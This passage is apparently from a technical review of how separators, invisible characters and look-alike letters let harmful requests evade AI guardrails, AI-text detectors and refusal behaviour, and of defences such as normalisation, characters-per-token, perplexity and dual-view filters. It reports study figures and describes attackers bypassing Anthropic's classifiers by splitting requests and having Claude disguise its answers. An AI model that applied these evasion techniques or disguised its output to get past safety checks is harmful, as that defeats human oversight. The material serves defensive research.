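With whitespace collapse, all nine detectors recovered 90 to 100% of their normal detection rate. The RoBERTa classifier normally flagged only 23% of the AI documents, so 90% recovery would mean catching about 21% of them. The result doesn't extend to separators inside words, because the added spaces were between words, where collapse restores the original spacing. It would leave "g a r d e n" unchanged.

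A rule for invisible characters also covers only the ones its author thought of. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tested two sanitisers on Laya, an open model that reads a text and chooses between named options, such as positive, neutral and negative. When they put a zero-width space after every character, a fine-tuned version of Laya got 72% of its previously correct answers wrong. Across 16 kinds of character change, those that increased the number of tokens more also tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean exactly the same order).

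The narrow sanitiser removed zero-width spaces and replaced Cyrillic look-alikes. Khan and P wrote it using only some of their attack types and finalised its code before they saw results on the others. The broad sanitiser applied NFKC, removed all invisible formatting characters, and replaced both Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. Both sanitisers also deleted sentences that seemed to contain instructions to the model.

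**Right answers lost to twelve Unicode changes**

| Cleaning | Fine-tuned Laya | Public Laya |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 36.2% |
| Narrow sanitiser | 23.7% | 25.2% |
| Broad sanitiser | 1.5% | 2.3% |

The broad sanitiser removed nearly all the damage, but Khan and P wrote it with the full list of attack types in mind. They describe its result as an upper bound on what such rules can achieve. The narrow sanitiser is a better guide to what happens when an attacker uses characters the developer did not expect.

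Cleaning still reduced losses much more than training did. When Khan and P trained Laya on texts with typing errors, look-alikes and zero-width spaces, its losses to the twelve changes were only 3.7 percentage points smaller than those of a model trained on the same number of additional unaltered texts. The twelve changes included soft hyphens, joiners and full-width letters, but not dots or ordinary spaces between letters. The results therefore support removing invisible characters but provide little evidence about repairing visible separators.

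### Why inserted spaces remained

Li and colleagues normalised requests that language models had stopped refusing after someone altered the text, then measured how often the models refused them again.

**Refusals restored by cleaning the request**

| Model | Digits in place of letters | Altered capitals | Inserted spaces | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
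| Llama-3.1-8B | 100%* | 100% | 0%* | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 80% | 33%* | 45% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 77% | 75% | 0% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 80% | 0% | 44% |

\* Three requests at most.

The figures with asterisks are weak evidence. Gemma's 33% must be one request out of three, and Llama's 0% for inserted spaces also comes from three requests at most. The evidence that cleaning failed on inserted spaces therefore comes mainly from the two Qwen models and Mistral.

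Li and colleagues do not list their cleaning rules, but judging by the results, the rules probably changed digits back into letters and made capitalisation regular. A 1 may stand for *i* or *l*, and this ambiguity could explain some of the failures with digits. The zeros for inserted spaces suggest that no rule joined the pieces of a word. Collapsing repeated spaces would still have produced zeros, because "gar den" has only one space.

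The zeros therefore show only that this set of rules failed on inserted spaces. Word segmentation might have restored some of the refusals, but the study does not report testing it. Normalisation worked better on digits and capitals, where the models usually refused again once the words had their normal spelling.

### Why Best-of-N variants did not merge

Normalisation can also make repeated attempts less effective. A deterministic filter always returns the same result for the same text, so if normalisation reduced 100 variants of a request to one form, the attacker would have one chance to pass the filter instead of 100.

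In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cleaned 100 Best-of-N variants of each harmful request with NFKC, case folding (treating capitals and small letters alike) and whitespace collapse. The variants had been made with shuffled letters, random capitals and altered characters. After cleaning, all 100 variants of each request still differed from one another.

This happens because case folding reverses only the random capitals, and none of the three rules can put scrambled letters back in order or replace a wrong letter.

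**How the cleaning rules treat random changes to "garden"**

| Change | Variant | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | `GaRdEn` | `garden` |
| Shuffled letters | `gdraen` | `gdraen` |
| Altered character | `gasden` | `gasden` |

Two variants can merge only if they have the same shuffled and altered letters, which is very unlikely in a whole sentence. The four middle letters of "garden" can appear in 24 orders, so ten such words can appear in 24¹⁰ combinations, or about 63 trillion. A hundred random draws will almost never include the same combination twice.

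Zhang and colleagues also placed WildGuard, an open guardrail, after the cleaning step, and it let through at least one cleaned variant for 93 of the 100 requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded on 88% as many requests as with no defence.

Llama Guard 3 did much better, but the cleaning step may not be the reason. With cleaning, the attack kept 26% of its undefended success, and in a separate round without cleaning it kept 18%. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing different rounds, so these figures are not evidence that cleaning made the guardrail worse, but they are not evidence that it helped either.

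The variants contained no inserted separators, so the study does not test separator obfuscation. If an attacker changed only the type and number of separators between letters, deleting all the separators would merge every variant. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers measure how many variants their rules merge instead of assuming normalisation works.

### Damage to ordinary text

Text normalisation can destroy information that a harmless user needs. Python, for example, uses line breaks and indentation to mark a program's structure, so collapsing whitespace can break working code. Deleting underscores turns the variable name "garden_area" into "gardenarea". NFKC changes "x²" into "x2", which has a different meaning in mathematics.

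Abbreviations and names cause similar trouble. Removing the dots and lowercasing the letters turns "U.S." into "us". A segmenter whose dictionary lacks the surname "Goforth" may split it into "go forth". A larger dictionary would help, but new names and slang will always be missing, and every added word creates new ways to divide a string of letters.

Rules designed for English can do more damage to text in other languages. A rule that deletes invisible characters would remove the non-joiner that Persian uses inside ordinary words to keep letters from connecting. It would also remove the zero-width spaces that writers may use to mark word boundaries in Khmer, which does not normally put visible spaces between words. A rule that joins runs of three single letters would turn the Czech phrase "a i v zimě" ("and even in winter") into "aiv zimě".

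Khan and P tested both sanitisers on 566 unaltered texts, including 120 in languages other than English. The narrow sanitiser did not change Laya's accuracy, and the broad one lowered it by at most 0.4 percentage points. But a model can often choose the right category even when a few words are damaged. A translator or programming assistant would need more of the text to be intact.

Many normalisers replace look-alike letters as well as removing separators. These are separate repairs, and Shill and Nandi found that a larger set of replacement rules can make matters worse. Their basic cleaning used a table of 47 look-alikes chosen to match one attack. They compared it with 1,861 entries from a Unicode list of confusable characters. Unicode designed that list for comparing names that look the same, such as web addresses, so its replacements may not produce correct spelling. For instance, a look-alike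 of capital *I* becomes a small *l*.

**Two look-alike tables on the main document collection**

| Table | Substituted letters reversed | Unaltered documents changed | Detectors with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 entries | 99.3% | 2.8% | 0 of 9 |
| 1,861 entries | 99.9% | 15.3% | 4 of 9 |

The longer table reversed slightly more substitutions than the short one but changed more than five times as many unaltered documents. It may not be responsible for the increases in false alarms from all four detectors. The version with the longer table also restored detection after extra spaces, so it apparently collapsed whitespace too. When the researchers added whitespace collapse to the short table, one of the four detectors, the RoBERTa classifier, raised more false alarms.

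The short table did well partly because it matched the attack. On a second document collection, where the attack used different look-alikes, the short table reversed only 61.8% of the substitutions, while the longer table reversed 98.0%. A short table avoids needless changes, but an attacker can look for characters it does not contain.

### When a classifier needs retraining

Shill and Nandi cleaned documents only when the detectors were scoring them, and did not retrain the detectors. They wanted to measure how much cleaning could restore by itself.

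Cleaning text only at inference works when the result resembles the classifier's training data, as it does after removing zero-width characters. Deleting every space produces text unlike normal training data, so Gröndahl and colleagues deleted the spaces from their training data too.

A detector may need a new threshold even when the cleaned text looks familiar. Shill and Nandi kept the thresholds they had set on uncleaned documents. If cleaning changes 15% of ordinary documents, a threshold that gave 1% false alarms before cleaning may no longer do so. Resetting it on cleaned documents would bring the rate back to about 1%, but the detector might then miss more AI-written text.

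### Cleaning the filter's copy or the model's input

An operator can normalise a copy of the request for the guardrail and pass the original to the model. This preserves code, names and formatting, because the model still receives exactly what the user typed. The operator can also use stronger rules on the copy, since a wrong repair affects only the guardrail's decision.

The guardrail can check several copies of a request, such as the original, one with single letters joined and one with all spaces removed, and block the request if any copy looks harmful. This helps with ambiguous text, but each copy adds another chance of a false alarm. If four copies each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The real figure would probably be lower, because copies of the same text tend to get the same verdict.

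Text normalisation can cause the guardrail and the model to receive different text, the mismatch that Chester exploited in Prompt Guard 2. It can also remove evidence of harm, as when GPT-3.5 cleaned a harmful text for Wei and colleagues and made it look harmless.

Cleaning the model's input avoids this mismatch and may let the model's own safeguards work. Refusals returned after Li and colleagues repaired digits and capitals, which shows that cleaning can help even without a separate filter. But a cleaning mistake changes the request itself, so the model may answer the wrong question or return broken code.

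Normalising the model's input can also help an attacker. Models cannot always read broken-up words, so repairing a request may help the model understand it. If the model does not refuse the plain version, normalisation has made a harmful answer more likely. The guardrail should therefore check the repaired text before the model receives it.

An operator can use different rules for the model's input and the guardrail's copy. Removing invisible characters is fairly safe for the model's input if the rule makes exceptions for languages and emoji that need them. Joining letters and changing word boundaries involve more guesswork, so they are better suited to the guardrail's copy.

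## Detecting broken-up text instead of repairing it

A detector only has to flag unusual text, so it avoids the wrong repairs that text normalisation can make when it infers the original words. The operator can then refuse the flagged text, ask the user to rewrite it in ordinary spelling, or pass it to a stronger filter. However, the detector can also flag harmless text that looks unusual.

Li and colleagues wrote a simple detector for their search of alignment datasets. It splits text at spaces and finds runs of four or more pieces with one to three letters each. It flags a run if at least half of its pieces are missing from a list of common short English words. The detector gave no false alarms on 500 prompts from the datasets, so a false-alarm rate above about 0.6% is unlikely. However, it needs several splits close together. It misses "Please water the gar den before lunch today" because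 "the gar den" is a run of only three short pieces.

### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, propose a detector that needs no word list. Tokenisers cover familiar text with a few long tokens and unfamiliar text with many short ones, so the filter calculates:

characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

A characters-per-token filter flags any text whose average falls below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokeniser. One passage averaged 4.8 characters per token in plain form and 2.1 after Zychlinski and Kainan encoded it by shifting its letters. The check adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenise the text anyway.

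The test of the filter used nearly 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections, each disguised in five ways: a letter-shifting cipher, Base64, binary digits, reversed text, and digits in place of letters. Including the originals, this gave about 120,000 prompts. A threshold was then chosen for each of four tokenisers to best separate disguised prompts from ordinary ones.

**Results on ciphers, encodings, reversed text and letter substitution**

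| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

None of the five disguises puts separators inside words, so these figures do not measure how well the filter detects separator obfuscation.

They are also a poor measure of false alarms, because five out of six test prompts were disguised. The separate results for each disguise are more useful. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five disguises, each compared with the same ordinary prompts. Because these figures are identical, most of the errors were probably the same ordinary prompts, wrongly flagged each time. If so, the filter flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts. The same reasoning gives about 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3.

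A false-alarm rate of 0.8% matters when few messages are disguised. If one message in 1,000 is disguised and the filter catches all of them, it will still raise about eight false alarms for each disguised message it catches.

The rate could be higher in practice. Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds and measured accuracy on the same prompts, and they describe no separate test set. Real users also write about a much wider range of subjects than the ordinary prompts covered. Well over half of those prompts came from two collections, one named after the video game Dota 2 and the other after Science On a Sphere, an educational display.

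### Separators and the sliding window

The next table estimates how the filter should respond to separators. It uses the invented tokeniser's token counts and counts each space as part of the token after it, as GPT-2's tokeniser does. The figures are calculations, not test results.

**Characters per token for altered forms of "garden"**

| Text | Characters | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `garden` | 6 | 1 | 6.0 |
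| `gar den` | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| `g a r d e n` | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |
| `g.arden` | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
| `g_a_r_d_e_n` | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |

In a longer run of spaced letters, almost every token is a space and a letter, so the average is close to 2, which is below all four thresholds. The partial split "gar den" stays above them because its pieces are still fairly long.

One broken word in a longer message barely changes the average token length. Suppose a message has 100 tokens averaging 4.5 characters, or 450 characters in all. Adding six two-character tokens gives 462 characters in 106 tokens, an average of 4.36. The message would need about 172 spaced letters for the average to fall below GPT-4o's threshold.

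Zychlinski and Kainan suggest a sliding window for mixed text. The filter calculates the average number of characters per token for the first five tokens, then for tokens two to six, and so on. A window that contains only spaced letters averages 2, however long the rest of the message is.

Short windows also make false alarms more likely. If each word and the full stop are separate tokens, the harmless phrase "so I do it." in the middle of a message has 12 characters in five tokens, including the space before "so". Its average of 2.4 characters per token is below every threshold in the table. A threshold of 2.2 would not flag this phrase and would still catch spaced letters, but other ordinary phrases might fall below it.

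Long messages give the filter many chances to raise a false alarm. A 500-token message contains 496 five-token windows. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. The real figure would be lower because overlapping windows tend to give similar results, but a threshold chosen for whole prompts is still unsuitable for windows. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate the window with one example and report no false-alarm rate for it.

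The test also used fixed disguises and did not include an attacker who adapts to the filter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that such tests can give a false sense of security. An attacker who knew the threshold could switch from letter spacing to partial splits, which barely lower the average.

### Code, short messages and other languages

Code often contains strings that tokenisers rarely encounter. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on language models that look for malicious software packages, gives "Hello World" and "_0x50e6" as examples. The first takes two tokens, averaging 5.5 characters each, and the second takes six, averaging about 1.2. Names like the second are common in JavaScript that an obfuscation program has made hard to read. A developer who asked for help with such code could trigger the filter, especially if the filter used a sliding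 window.

The filter can also flag very short harmless messages. Zychlinski and Kainan report that it can recognise disguised text from about three tokens. But "Hi" is usually one token of two characters, so it averages as few characters per token as spaced letters do. A minimum length would prevent this false alarm, but it would also exempt very short disguised messages.

Chinese and Arabic text has a low average even when written normally. To recognise such text, Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokeniser, which usually uses more than one token for each Chinese or Arabic character. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens. Decoding those tokens one at a time produces at least six characters, which is at least twice the original length. Ordinary English stays the same length. A ratio of decoded length to original length above 1 therefore indicates another writing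 system, and the filter can avoid treating the text as disguised English.

One Chinese character in an otherwise English message can also push the ratio above 1, so exempting the whole message would leave any separators in the English part unchecked. Checking each part separately would avoid this. The filter would still not cover disguised text in Chinese or Arabic, which Zychlinski and Kainan do not address.

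### Perplexity filters

An older kind of detector uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines this measure, called perplexity, for a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log Pr(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁))

Pr is the probability the model gives each token *wᵢ* based on the tokens before it, and the sum covers all *n* tokens. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

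*SafeDecoding* (2024) describes a typical filter of this kind. It uses GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of each request and flags any request whose perplexity exceeds the highest value among the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. None of those requests can trigger the filter, because it is meant to detect only strange text and leaves plainly written harmful requests to other safeguards.

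Letter spacing does not necessarily raise perplexity, because a run of easily predicted letters can offset a surprising first letter. Suppose a model gives the *g* in "g a r d e n" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each of the other five letters a probability of 1 in 2. The perplexity of the six tokens is about 8. If the plain word "garden" is a single token with a probability of 1 in 100 in the same place, its perplexity is 100.

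A partial split may add only one or two surprising tokens, which raise the perplexity of a long message only slightly. One token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity of a 100-token text from 20 to about 21. Some filters therefore also measure the perplexity of short sections of the message.

Zychlinski and Kainan compared perplexity with characters per token, using small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to calculate perplexity. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate ordinary prompts from disguised ones, but adding characters per token did. Perplexity's weakness may be partly because some disguises are predictable, since a model can easily predict the next character in a long string of zeros and ones. Perplexity also takes more computation, because the filter has to run a language model.

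Neither method is designed to detect jailbreaks in ordinary prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluently written jailbreak attempts. The filter flagged none of them at any threshold, although 346 of the attempts succeeded.

### Comparing the raw and normalised text

A dual-view check compares the raw text with a normalised copy and treats a difference between them as a possible warning. If normalisation changes "g.a.r.d.e.n" to "garden", someone may have disguised the word. The check also shows exactly where the change is, so it can catch a single altered word that would barely affect an average over a long message.

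A difference between the original and normalised text is weak evidence on its own, because normalisation also changes harmless text. It changed 2.8% of ordinary documents in Shill and Nandi's test. The operator can reduce false alarms by considering the type of change. A change that joins six single letters into a dictionary word is more suspicious than one that replaces a non-breaking space.

A guardrail's verdicts on the two versions provide stronger evidence. If the guardrail rates the raw text harmless and the normalised copy harmful, the separators may have hidden harmful content. If it rates only the raw text harmful, normalisation may have removed the evidence, so the operator should keep the verdict on the raw text.

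Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, supports detecting such text by its meaning as well as its spelling. He put a phrase with digits in place of letters into a comment in harmless code and asked three language models to analyse the code. All three recognised the phrase in all 100 trials, and none of them acted on it. Schwarz recommends normalising such text before safety checks and warns that strictly blocking unusual characters could cause many false alarms.

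*PhantomLint* (2025) describes a similar comparison for instructions hidden in documents. The method first looks for text that resembles an instruction to a language model, which avoids an alarm for every harmless piece of hidden text. It then compares the document's stored text with what optical character recognition reads from the page. This kind of comparison could expose a zero-width space, which is stored but not visible on the page. It would not flag a dot, because a dot appears in both versions.

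A dual-view check can only find changes that the normaliser makes. If the rules leave "gar den" as it is, the two versions are identical and the check flags nothing.

### Separators in a model's answer

Separators can also appear in a model's output. An attacker might ask for an answer with a dot between all the letters and delete the dots afterwards. If the output filter does not recognise "g.a.r.d.e.n" as "garden", it can miss harmful content just as an input filter can.

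*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports this weakness in an Anthropic safeguard for Claude. The safeguard covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and used classifiers trained on artificial examples based on a written set of rules. One classifier checked the user's input, and another checked the answer without access to the input. Attackers got past the first by spreading a request across harmless-looking parts of a longer text. They got past the second by asking Claude to disguise its answer, for example with separators, code words or riddles.

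Code words are especially hard to detect from the answer alone. Suppose a user asks for gardening advice and tells the model to call tulips "spoons". Advice to bury spoons in autumn makes little sense without the request. Separators do not hide the meaning in this way, so a well-trained output filter could recognise "g.a.r.d.e.n" without seeing the request. The request is still useful evidence because it contains the instruction to write that way.

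Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, reading each batch with the conversation so far. A request whose parts looked harmless may become recognisably harmful once the model starts putting them together. The classifier needed no special training, as the team simply gave its normal input classifier the answer as well as the request.

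Paid testers looked for jailbreaks in both systems. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, where "detailed" meant at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but chance could explain the difference, since the older system's rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. The attacks used many techniques, so the result also doesn't show how much the exchange classifier helps against separators alone.

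### What altered answers cost the model

A model's answers can get worse when it writes them in an altered form. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, under two attacks that split up the request and altered the output.

**Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond**

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain request and answer | 74.2% |
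| First attack | 32.3% |
| Second attack | 49% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The model scored only slightly above that under the first attack, and kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the second. The test does not show how much of the loss came from altering the answer and how much from splitting the request, and a simple separator might reduce accuracy less than either attack. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability, so this loss of accuracy is not a reliable safeguard.

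### Refusals and compute cost

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model now had to check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by adding a first stage that uses less compute, checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the main classifier. More false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

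The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a small calculation on internal values that the protected model already produces. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score.

**Anthropic's four systems**

| System | Compute cost, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
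|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system flagged one request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The systems protected different models, so small differences between their refusal rates mean little. The last vulnerability rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single successful attack in about 198,000 queries.

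The probe may have an advantage against separators because it works on the model's own internal values. A separate guardrail can miss a word that the model recognises, but if the model has put "g a r d e n" back together, its internal values may contain evidence of the whole word. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this.

A characters-per-token filter could also serve as a first stage, sending the messages it flags to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. Refusing 0.8% of ordinary messages would give a refusal rate 16 times that of Anthropic's final system on its own traffic. A second check on those messages would add little computation, and harmless code or an unusual name could still pass.
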